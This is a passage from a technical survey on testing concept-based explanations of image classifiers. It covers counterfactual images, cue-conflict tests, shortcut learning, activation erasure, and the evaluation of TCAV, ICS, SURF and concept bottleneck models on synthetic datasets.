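The decoder-only estimate is close to the true effect for scenes, as it was for BARS (0.59 against 0.58 at 99/1). The estimate that starts from a real image is only about half the true effect in the strongly correlated scenes and bars. For faces, it nearly matches the StarGAN estimate, but this is weak confirmation because both compare a real photograph with an edited copy and could miss the same part of the effect.

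The generative network learns from the same correlated images as the classifier, so it may change two concepts when asked to change one. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Switching the class label should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless, randomly assigned label should have almost none. For the digits, these effects were 0.152 and 0.003. Passing both checks makes an estimate more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

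Sometimes a researcher wants other concepts to change along with the one being tested. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), the intervention "not young" also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, because the framework's causal model includes these consequences of age. CaCE holds them fixed. The framework therefore measures how the output changes when a person is older and the usual consequences of age follow, while CaCE measures only the effect of the remaining signs of age.

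Unintended changes are harder to deal with. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained an image generator with separate controls for seven features that doctors look for in skin lesions. Turning up pigmentation raised an independent detector's readings by 3.2 standard deviations for pigmentation and 7.2 for a blue-whitish veil. A classifier's response to the pigmentation control therefore reflects several features together.

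To test whether such an imperfect tool could still give the right answer, Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four features. They matched the training images on the other six features so the classifiers could not use them as shortcuts. The researchers identified the correct feature for all 16 classifiers using the generated images, and for 11 using TCAV. However, 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels also produced statistically significant responses. Because significance alone is therefore not evidence of use, the researchers used these 18 classifiers as a baseline. Real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly as the baseline, relative to the overall spread of each classifier's outputs.

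### Which concept wins a conflict

Switching one concept measures its effect in isolation, while cue-conflict images show which of two concepts the network follows when they disagree. Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a residual network and a vision transformer on images where colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well. All three followed colour in nearly 100 percent of cases. The predictions of the fully connected network and the transformer matched the other concepts only at the chance rate of one third, while the residual network also followed size, shape and orientation to some extent. The order of preference was stable over ten random starts, and without colour as a cue, the networks mainly followed size.

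The best-known conflict images combine shape and texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them with style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional networks named the texture more often than the shape, while people did the opposite. Later work has criticised both the images and the scoring. Style transfer doesn't cleanly separate shape from texture, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" also carries colours and fragments of outline.

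Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that one cue is often much easier to see than the other. They also object to the usual score, which is shape answers divided by shape and texture answers combined. A network that names the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent gets the same score as one that names them in 80 and 20 percent. Such scores also depend on restricting which labels a network can choose. When the researchers let networks choose among all their labels, only 4 percent of answers matched the shape and 21 percent matched the texture.

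Synthetic images solve some of these problems. A program can paint a square red without adding any part of a triangle's outline. Colour or shape may still be easier to see, so researchers should check that people and networks can recognise each cue alone. They should also report the share of answers that follow colour, shape, or neither.

Even a clean conflict test doesn't measure how much the losing concept matters. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes the test as measuring which concept dominates when the two disagree, which is different from how much the network relies on each in ordinary recognition. Suppose a network gives a class 1.0 points if the colour fits and 0.9 points if the shape fits. Colour wins every conflict, which makes shape look irrelevant, but switching one concept at a time shows effects of 1.0 for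 colour and 0.9 for shape.

### Correlation and ease of extraction

In the BARS results, reliance grew with correlation. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied the second influence, how easily a network can extract a concept, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with two features and controlled each one's reliability and prominence separately. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time. The shortcut was no more reliable, and usually less, but the researchers made it more prominent by multiplying its part of the input by a larger number.

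Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable in such data, because a classifier that uses two imperfect features can be more accurate than one that uses only one of them. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Their reliance score is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that relies on both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score.

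When the two features were equally reliable, the networks preferred the more prominent one. With enough extra prominence, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear networks had little. A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network gives a rule for the trade-off. If $a$ is a feature's prominence and $\mu$ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with its reliability, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

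$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2.$$

Reliabilities of 90 and 85 percent correspond to values of $\mu$ in the ratio 1.24 to 1. By this rule, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature is more than 1.24 times as prominent as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact threshold may not hold for real networks.

The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made the circle up to five times as large. ResNet18, a residual network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large, the network over-relied on it even when its colour was the less reliable hint. Size may also explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, the networks relied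 on the background far more than its reliability justified. Enlarging the birds in the training images, removing patches of the background or turning it grey made the networks more accurate at classifying birds on the wrong background.

Scimeca and colleagues measured ease of extraction differently, by looking for the smallest residual network that could learn each concept's labels. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order nearly matches the networks' preferences. They also took networks that already followed shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights and retrained them on data where every concept predicted the label. The larger the disturbance, the more these networks switched to colour, while networks that already followed colour kept doing so. Solutions based on colour therefore seem to occupy a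 larger region of the possible weights, which makes training more likely to find one.

Lovering and Pavlick found that earlier training also matters. They paired each of 18 classes of shapes with a colour, which appeared in 90, 99 or 100 percent of that class's training images, or only as often as chance (5.6 percent). They then tested the networks on matched images in which colour was one of the background settings. When the colour had appeared only at chance in training, accuracy was about 98 percent. When it had appeared in 99 percent of the class's training images, networks pretrained on large collections of photographs were still about 75 percent accurate. Even when colour had predicted the class perfectly, these networks classified about half the test images by the class's real features, such as shape.

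Networks without pretraining did worse, and Lovering and Pavlick suggest that pretraining creates a preference for shape over colour. However, they trained the networks without pretraining directly on the task, but froze the pretrained ones and trained only a linear classifier on top. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much of each network could adapt to the coloured images.

### Intervening on activations

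Tests that change the input show whether a network as a whole responds to a concept. A researcher has to change the activations to find out where in the network the effect arises and whether it depends on the direction a probe has found. The usual methods are to erase the direction by projecting it out, as in amnesic probing, or to shift the activations along it by a chosen amount.

Lovering and Pavlick erased one of three properties (layout, shape or type of outline) from the final activations of five networks. They used the same kind of repeated projection as Kumar and colleagues, but reported results after the first round. Probes for the erased property dropped to around chance, while probes for the other properties mostly remained accurate. In all five networks, class predictions for the erased property stayed far above chance, although they should have dropped to chance if they depended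 on the erased direction. Further rounds of erasure damaged the predictions for every property, including the properties the researchers had meant to keep.

One explanation is that the class predictions and the probe use different parts of the activations. Suppose a network stores layout twice and the probe relies on the cleaner copy. Erasing that copy makes the probe fail, but the class predictions can still use the other. Lovering and Pavlick also consider that the network may store whole classes separately from their parts, or that a linear method may not remove the property completely. So even if the predictions survive erasure, the network may still use the concept.

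They then looked for signs that earlier layers combine the simple properties into classes. The average accuracy of class predictions at each layer was close to the accuracy expected from combining the probes' answers. But for most networks, the probes and the class predictions made different mistakes on individual images until the final layer, so the result was inconclusive.

A drop in performance can mislead too, as it did with the text classifiers of Kumar and colleagues. In the worked example on correlated concepts, erasing the mixed red vector lowered a blue triangle's output from 1 to 0.64. More generally, suppose the output reads the amount of triangle along a direction $w$, and the researcher erases a red direction $v$, where both have length one and their cosine is $c$. The output for an image with one unit of triangle and no red then falls from 1 to

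$$w\cdot\big(w-(w\cdot v)\,v\big)=1-c^2.$$

Erasing red removes 36 percent of the triangle signal at a cosine of 0.6, as in that example, but only 4 percent at 0.2. Erasing either concept therefore damages both. The calculation is the same whether the network merged the two directions or a correlated probe set mixed them, so you can't tell from the damage which happened.

The data used to train the probes can affect the result of this test. Lovering and Pavlick trained some probes for each property on many combinations of the other two properties, and others on only one combination. When they used only one, erasing a property sometimes damaged the others.

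Shifting has the same weakness, because a step of length $s$ along $v$ changes the triangle output by $sc$. Unlike erasure, it lets the researcher vary $s$ and check that the output changes in proportion. It can also isolate a concept when its direction is not mixed with those of other concepts, as in the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, where a shift reversed the answer for one feature and left the answer for the other unchanged. But a long step may produce activations that no image would produce, so a strong response to it is weak evidence that the network ordinarily uses the concept.

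A safer approach is to start from a counterfactual pair. If changing a square from blue to red changes the output, the researcher can copy activations from the run on the red version into the run on the blue one, layer by layer or unit by unit. Each copied value comes from a real image. The resulting change in output shows how much of the known effect passes through that part of the network. Mixing activations from two images can still produce an unusual combination, but the researcher can compare each result with the full effect of changing the square's color in the input.

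### Are the test images too unfamiliar?

Cue-conflict images are open to a similar objection. If a network was trained only on red triangles, its answer to a red square may reflect how it responds to unfamiliar images instead of how it uses colour. This is a real problem with the texture-shape images, since about three quarters of the networks' unrestricted answers matched neither cue.

One reply is to include a few such images in the training set, as BARS already does. At 99/1, one horizontal bar in a hundred was green, so the network had trained on every kind of image in the test, yet colour still had an effect of 0.58. Complete unfamiliarity can't explain that effect, although the exceptions were rare in training.

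But the exceptions also train the network to ignore colour, because their correct labels reward it for doing so. In BARS, the effect fell from 0.58 with 1 percent exceptions to 0.47 with 2 percent, and was zero with 10 percent in the separate comparison. Lovering and Pavlick's 99 percent setting leaves about ten exceptions among the 1,000 training images in each class. With these exceptions, the pretrained networks were 75 percent accurate on the test images, compared with about 50 percent without them. Adding exceptions may therefore remove the reliance that the test was supposed to measure.

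The number of exceptions needed depends on the concepts. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, using sequences of ten numbers. The number 2 appeared in every positive training example, but the label depended on another feature. They then replaced between 0 and 50 percent of the training set with exceptions, which contained a 2 but not the other feature. When the other feature was just as easy to extract (the presence of a 1), 0.1 percent was enough for the network to stop relying on the 2. When it was hard to extract (the first number equals the last), the network kept making errors even with a large share of exceptions.

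The reply therefore works well when the original correlation was imperfect, because the training set already contains the necessary exceptions and the test images are rare but not new. If the two concepts always occurred together, training on added exceptions produces a different network. Training several networks with 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent exceptions would show how quickly the reliance disappears, but the result at 0 percent would still be open to the objection.

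FunnyBirds suggests a compromise for birds that could count as several classes because a part is missing. For colour and shape, this would mean training on red squares and accepting either the colour-based or the shape-based answer. The network would become familiar with these images without learning that one concept is right. However, it would also learn that both answers are acceptable, which could weaken its original preference for colour or shape.

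## Checking explanation methods against the known answer

A tester can find out which concepts a network uses by repainting objects and measuring how the output changes. The tester can then run an explanation method on the same network and check whether it identifies the same concepts. This check is only as reliable as the known answer. Some studies measured what the network responds to, while others inferred it from the labels or from the network's accuracy.

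An explanation method can fail in several ways, which call for different checks.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Colour gets a high score in a network that ignores it | Compare with a network that needs colour |
| Miss | Colour gets a low score in a network that needs it | Compare with a network that ignores colour |
| Wrong size | A tiny effect scores as high as a large one | Compare scores with the effect of switching the concept |
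| Wrong direction | The score is negative for a concept that helps the class | Compare signs with the true effect and between layers |
| Wrong name | The "red" vector responds to triangles | Use images with one concept and without the other |
| Instability | Retraining the vector changes the score | Repeat with new samples |

The model contrast score combines the checks for false alarms and misses. The tester trains two networks on the same images. Network $F_1$ has to recognise concept $C$, and network $F_2$ has a task for which $C$ is irrelevant. If $T_{k,C}(F)$ is the explanation method's score for concept $C$ and class $k$ in network $F$, the contrast is

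$$\mathrm{MCS}_C = T_{C,C}(F_1)-\max_k T_{k,C}(F_2).$$

The evaluation uses only images that the networks classify correctly, so that the networks' errors do not count against the explanation method. Because of the maximum, a false alarm in any one class lowers the contrast. For TCAV the ideal contrast is 0.5, since a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one about 0.5. A contrast of 1 is too high, because the irrelevant concept must then have scored 0, which indicates a consistently negative influence.

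### Striped triangles in Elements

Nicolson and colleagues tested TCAV on the class "striped triangles" in two versions of Elements. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, only stripes and triangle scored high across several layers, which is the right answer. When only triangles could be red, red also scored high.

TCAV also passed a test about location. In a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", the scores were high for vectors trained on stripes or triangles in the left half of the image. Vectors trained on the right half often scored no better than random ones.

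Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for red a false alarm. Of their 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of these correctly. They conclude that the network is unlikely to use red.

Perfect accuracy on the 2,374 images would not show that the network ignores red. The correct answer for all of them is "yes", so a network that counts red as evidence for "yes" would make no errors on them. Any errors would occur in the other 2,626 images, for example when a solid red triangle appears next to a striped square. Even perfect accuracy on those images would not rule out every use of red, as three made-up networks show.

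- Network A gives a score of 5 if the image contains a striped triangle and −5 otherwise.
- Network B does the same but adds 1 if anything in the image is red.
- Network C gives a score of 5 if the image contains a striped object that is triangular or red, and −5 otherwise.

Each network outputs "yes" when its score is above zero. If only triangles can be red, all three networks classify every image correctly. The table shows the effect of repainting one object in an image with no other red object and no other striped triangle.

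| Network | Errors on permitted images | Striped triangle, blue to red | Striped square, blue to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No change | No change |
| B | None | Score rises by 1 | Score rises by 1 |
| C | None | No change | Score rises by 10, answer becomes "yes" |

A tester can distinguish network A from the other two by showing each network striped red squares and recording its score as well as its answer. Nicolson and colleagues report no such test. Striped red squares would be new to the network, so the tester should also check how it responds to other new combinations.

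A real network might resemble network C because it also has to detect striped red objects, which are a separate class. In this version of Elements, every striped red object is a striped triangle, so the network could reuse its detector for striped red objects for "striped triangles" without losing accuracy.

The 2,374 correct answers show that the network does not require red. If the program is equally likely to choose any of the 27 permitted kinds of object, then in about 63 percent of images with a striped triangle, the striped triangles are all blue or green. If it chooses the colour first, the figure is about 27 percent. Either way, a network that responded only to striped red objects would have missed hundreds of images.

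The high score for red may therefore be a false alarm or a correct result. Nicolson and colleagues warn more generally that entangled vectors can mislead. Their warning doesn't depend on this case, because TCAV also scored colour well above 0.5 in the 60/40 version of BARS, where switching the colour had no measurable effect.

They also argue that testers can tell from the design of Elements how much each concept truly influences an accurate network. This is roughly right when all combinations occur, because a network that relied heavily on an irrelevant colour would make mistakes. But network B would still be perfectly accurate on such images. TCAV counts signs, so it could score that extra point as highly as a decisive effect. The tester therefore has to measure the influence of red even in the uncorrelated version.

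### When layers disagree

TCAV scores for the same concept and class may contradict each other across layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to count toward the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. Probes classified shapes with over 93 percent accuracy at each layer, so poor concept vectors are not an obvious explanation for the contradiction.

Nicolson and colleagues measure such disagreement with a layer consistency score. For one concept and one class, let $q$ be the share of layers where the TCAV score lies above the average for random vectors, counting only statistically significant scores. The consistency is

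$$S=|2(q-0.5)|,$$

which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. The simple version of Elements has 69 classes and ten concepts, which makes 690 sets of scores. The average consistency was 0.841. By comparison, four layers with random signs would average 0.375. In 38 of the 690 sets, or 5.5 percent, the consistency was below 0.2, and all of these were even splits. About 23 percent of the sets scored 0.5 or less.

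A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a similar average of 0.868. Judging by its penultimate layer, stripes help the classes "tiger" and "leopard", but judging by earlier layers, stripes don't matter.

We should expect some disagreement, because a step along a vector in one layer rarely has the same effect as a fixed step in the next. Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. Adding 2 to a unit's value raises the ReLU's output by 2 if the value was 1, by 1 if it was −1, and not at all if it was −3, so no fixed step after the ReLU matches all three cases.

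Nicolson and colleagues prove more generally that a vector in one layer has an exact counterpart in a later layer only if the function the network computes between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that is periodic along the vector. They think a trained network is unlikely to meet this condition. When they optimised a later-layer vector to match a given earlier one, some mismatch always remained. Ordinary concept vectors matched less well than the optimised ones but better than random vectors.

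They suspect that vectors from different layers capture different parts of a concept. When they generated images to match the vector for "car" at each layer, the images showed boxy shapes for early layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. They recommend computing TCAV at several layers.

However, a score can be wrong even when the layers agree. If red and triangle are correlated in the probe set, the red vector can partly represent triangle at every layer. The scores then have the same error at every layer, and the consistency score would be 1.

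### A colour the network ignores

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on a network whose use of colour they had measured. They trained a small three-layer network to classify the bars in BARS as horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation. It classified every test image correctly. Its outputs for the red and green versions of each test bar differed by an average of 0.0011, where 1 would be a complete switch.

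Colour was still perfectly readable from all three layers, and its TCAV result was significant in two of them. Its influence appeared positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. The sensitivities were small, but TCAV scores do not depend on their size.

When the colour vector was retrained on new samples, the TCAV score of an irrelevant concept was usually close to 0 or 1, and could flip between the two, instead of staying near 0.5. A significance test on one set of vectors can therefore find a clear effect where there is almost none.

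Goyal and colleagues reported a TCAV score of zero for colour on balanced bars. If that zero has its usual meaning, a consistently negative influence, their result agrees with this one. The two seem to conflict because Goyal and colleagues interpreted the zero as no importance. Schrouff and colleagues cite that work for a similar finding.

### Counting the size of the effect

Schrouff and colleagues propose a replacement, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which takes size into account. ICS adapts integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's sensitivity along a path between two inputs. The calculation for one image has four steps.

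1. Choose a baseline with activations $a'$, such as those of a black image.
2. Move in a straight line from $a'$ to the image's own activations $a$.
3. Average the sensitivity to the concept along the way.
4. Multiply by the distance between $a'$ and $a$ in the direction of the concept vector $v_C$.

If $h_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k=(a-a')\cdot v_C\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\,d\alpha .$$

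Averaging this over many images gives a score for the whole class.

The formula becomes simple at the last layer of a network with two classes. Let the baseline be the nearest point where the network is undecided, $p$ the predicted probability for the image, and $c$ the cosine between the concept vector and the direction that determines the output. Then

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C=c^2\,(p-0.5).$$

If $c$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.99, the integrated score is about 0.005. TCAV would give the same concept a score of 1, because a step along its vector raises the output for every image.

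The new score doesn't solve the problem of mixed vectors. In the worked example where only triangles may be red, the red vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the triangle direction, which alone determines the output. At $p=0.99$, triangle scores 0.49 and red scores 0.18. The false alarm is smaller than with TCAV but remains. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that confounding affects both methods.

### Results on bars and pasted objects

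To calculate the model contrast score on BARS, Schrouff and colleagues trained a second network to classify the bars by colour. The table shows median contrasts over repeated training of the vectors. The last two columns use different baselines for the integrated score.

| Concept | Layer | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
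| Orientation | 2 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Orientation | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Colour | 2 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Colour | 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

None of the TCAV medians is near 0.5. In five of the six rows, the 95 percent interval for TCAV runs from 0 to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the samples used to train the vector. The integrated score separated the relevant concept from the irrelevant one every time, and its intervals were much narrower.

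The second dataset, BAM, has photographs of ten kinds of object pasted onto photographs of ten kinds of scene, balanced so that neither predicts the other. One network learned to classify the object and another the scene. The table shows median contrasts at the last layer of a ResNet-50.

| Concept | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Bird | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.75 |
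| Bamboo forest | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 | 0.83 |

The baseline for these integrated scores is the image's activations minus 100 times the concept vector, so the score is the drop in the predicted probability after the subtraction. The contrasts fall to between 0.15 and 0.21 with a black image as the baseline, and to between 0.03 and 0.06 with the undecided point. At earlier layers, the integrated score separated the concepts less well, and with some baselines hardly at all.

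The size of an integrated score can therefore be interpreted only relative to its baseline. Schrouff and colleagues note that subtracting too much of the vector makes every direction look relevant and subtracting too little makes every score small, but they didn't settle how much to subtract. Subtracting a vector is also different from repainting an object. They found inputs that looked identical to the original image and left the network's prediction unchanged, even though their activations had the opposite concept value.

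Reducing the number of probe images from 30 per unit in the layer to 0.1 per unit also lowered the contrast on BARS from 45 to 15 percent. With few images, many directions separate the concept equally well, and most of them align poorly with the direction the network uses.

These tests compare a network that depends on a concept with one that doesn't, so they catch false alarms and misses. They don't show whether an integrated score of 0.4 reflects twice the influence of a score of 0.2. The correlated versions of BARS would allow such a test, because switching the colour in them had intermediate effects, such as 0.39 and 0.58.

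Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants who saw no explanation were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw scores for the whole class and 82 percent for those who also saw scores for each image. The scores for each image may have helped by partly revealing the answer, since an integrated score depends on the predicted probability for that image.

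### Toy images with adjustable confounding

Some explanation methods search a network's activations for concepts instead of testing concepts a person has chosen. ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, looks for a set of vectors from which the network's predictions can be recovered. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) argues that such vectors may only correlate with the concepts that affect the predictions. The paper's method, HI-Concept, also rewards vectors whose removal changes the predictions.

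They tested both methods on a version of Yeh and colleagues' images, in which only five of the 15 shapes determine the labels. To add confounding, they linked each of these five shapes to one of five irrelevant shapes, and each of those to one of the remaining five. The parameter $p$ is the probability that two linked shapes are both present or both absent. When $p$ is 0.5, the two shapes are independent. At the strongest setting, 0.75, their correlation coefficient is 0.5.

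Zhao and colleagues removed one discovered concept at a time and measured how much less accurately the remaining concepts recovered the network's predictions. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Setting $p$ | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 6.2 |

They conclude that the advantage of HI-Concept grows with confounding, but the evidence is thin. The advantage increases only at the last setting, and all the experiments used a single random seed. ConceptSHAP's concepts had about as much effect at 0.75 as at 0.50, although confounding should have made them worse.

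The comparison also favours HI-Concept, because its training rewards almost the same quantity that the test measures. These numbers are calculated without using the known answer. Zhao and colleagues show pictures of a few discovered concepts but do not report how many match the five shapes that determine the labels. That count would show directly whether the method avoids the irrelevant shapes.

Rane and colleagues made better use of the known answer in their microscope-lens experiment. The correct importance of the lens was zero no matter how often it appeared with melanoma, so any score above zero was an error.

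### Testing the measures themselves

Kumar and Ahuja questioned tests that remove a concept and measure how the predictions change in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026). The removal can be incomplete, disturb other concepts, or produce activations unlike those of any real image.

The proposed measure, SURF, checks whether an explanation is enough to rebuild the network's output. The explanation consists of concept vectors and a weight for each concept and class. For each class, SURF multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by its weight and adds up the results to predict the class score. It then compares the predicted probabilities of all classes with the network's own. The error is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

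To test the measure, Kumar and Ahuja needed explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They treated the weights of the network's last layer as a perfect explanation and then randomised parts of it. They also scored the same explanations with two older measures, from the papers that introduced ConceptSHAP and a method called ICE. The last two columns show how often the rebuilt output had the same top class as the network's output.

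| Explanation | SURF error | ICE measure | ConceptSHAP measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random weights | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random weights and vectors | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

The ICE measure did not detect the random weights because it does not use the weights. The ConceptSHAP measure trains an extra network to rebuild the activations, and it gave the completely random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly.

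Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs. Their errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. One method, HU-MCD, reproduced the network's top class for 99.7 percent of images but still had an error of 0.384. Checking only the top class would have missed most of this error.

SURF works only at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations. It also can't detect when an explanation gives a direction the wrong name. If red and triangle always occur together in the images, an explanation that calls their shared direction "red" can reproduce every output perfectly, even if the network responds only to triangles. The comparison did not test for this error because its photographs contained no controlled confounder.

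*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) plants known patterns in synthetic signals, such as a square or a triangle added to a noisy wave. It trains networks to tell the patterns apart and uses two scores to compare methods that discover concepts. One score measures how much of a discovered concept lies inside a planted pattern. The other measures whether the concepts a method identifies as important lie inside the planted patterns.

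Their method, CENDRe, located the patterns about as well as an older method, ECLAD-ts, and did better on importance. The ranking was the same for signals with a confounder. The versions of CENDRe that choose the number of concepts automatically scored slightly lower on location than ECLAD-ts. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest this is partly because the networks rely on only part of each pattern. For squares, CENDRe highlighted mainly the corners, where the signal differs most from the wave.

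This explanation doesn't fit the location score well. The score measures how much of a concept lies inside the pattern, so a concept that covers only the corners can score as high as one that covers the whole square. It therefore can't show which parts of the square the network uses. To find out, one could smooth away the corners in some test signals and the flat tops in others, then compare the changes in output.

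## Separating concepts that the network or the probe has merged

Researchers try to keep correlated concepts apart by changing how a network learns or by correcting the concept vectors afterwards. If only the probe has merged red and triangle, better vectors can recover the two directions that the network already has. If the network itself has merged them, a method that still produces two directions has imposed a distinction that the network lacks. Researchers can check a corrected vector by repainting an object and seeing whether the output changes as the vector predicts.

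### One detector with two names

In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from an image, and the second part computes the answer from those predictions. For a photograph of a bird, the first part might output probabilities for "black bill" and "white belly", and the second part would use them to predict the species. A user can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any wrong concept predictions.

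The training labels record only whether a concept is present, not where it is in the image, so the network can base its "black bill" output on any feature that accompanies black bills. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a photograph, and a trained model still predicted the bill's properties with high confidence. It predicted two of these properties with high confidence even when the whole head was missing.

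They then used CLEVR's image generator to control the correlations. Each image contained two to four objects, and the concepts were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They trained ResNet-18 networks to report which shapes were present, and tested them on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

As the correlation between torus and icosphere increased, accuracy for the torus stayed high, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. The researchers then trained networks for each of the fifteen possible pairs of shapes, with the two shapes always occurring together. The table shows five of these pairs.

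| Pair | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6 |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 144.0 |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9 |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5 |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5 |

The individual accuracies vary widely, but their sum is always close to 144, ranging from 142.6 to 146.2 across all fifteen pairs. Heidemann and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but we should expect it if the two outputs always give the same answer, because exactly one of them is then wrong whenever an image contains only one of the two shapes. If test images contain two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, 56 percent of them contain exactly one shape of any given pair. The two error rates then add up to 56 points, and the two accuracies to 144.

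These networks had therefore learned a single detector for both shapes, and they confused the two in practically every image that contained only one of them. The two accuracies show what the detector responds to. If it responds to only one shape, the accuracies should be 100 and 44 percent, as they nearly are for torus and icosphere. If it responds to either shape, both should be 72 percent, as for sphere and icosphere. The detector usually responded to the cone or the torus if one of them was in the pair, and Heidemann and colleagues suggest that these shapes' unusual features make them easier to learn.

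The correlation also lowered accuracy for concepts outside the correlated pair. When cubes always occurred with tori, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77.2 percent. Cubes and cylinders may share features that the network never learned because it could use tori to identify cubes. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy for cylinders by 21.1 points, but it did not help with the correlated pair. Cubes and tori had identical labels, so nothing in the training taught either network to tell them apart.

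### Giving the exceptions more weight

If the correlation is imperfect, some training images contain only one of the two shapes. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the training penalty for errors on these images by a fixed weight. They again trained one network per concept.

| Concept and its companion | Correlation | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
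| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

Weighting removed 55 and 41 percent of the errors at the two lower correlations, but only 31 percent at a correlation of 0.94. The measured gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best weights using the test images. The method can't work at a correlation of 1, because every image then follows the correlation, leaving no exceptions to weight.

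Weighting changes what the network learns, so any separation it achieves is real. But because it produces a new network, an auditor can't use it to find out whether an existing one uses red.

It can also be hard to notice that a repair is needed. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, accuracy on ordinary test images looked fine because torus and icosphere were correlated there too. The problem showed up when Heidemann and colleagues removed the icosphere from images and checked whether the output changed to "absent", and also when they compared accuracy on images where the two labels agree with accuracy on images where they differ.

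### Measuring the purity of a concept output

Even an accurate concept output can carry information about other concepts. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) calls this an impurity and proposes two scores for it. Some of this information is legitimate. If red objects are usually triangles, even a perfect red detector helps to predict triangles. The oracle impurity score therefore counts only the difference between how well the concept outputs predict other concepts and how well the true labels do.

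To compute it, a researcher trains a small non-linear model to predict the label of concept $j$ from the output for concept $i$, and records its AUROC as $\hat\pi_{ij}$. Doing the same with the true label of concept $i$ in place of the output gives $\pi_{ij}$. For $k$ concepts, the score is

$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\hat\pi_{ij}-\pi_{ij}\big)^2},$$

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

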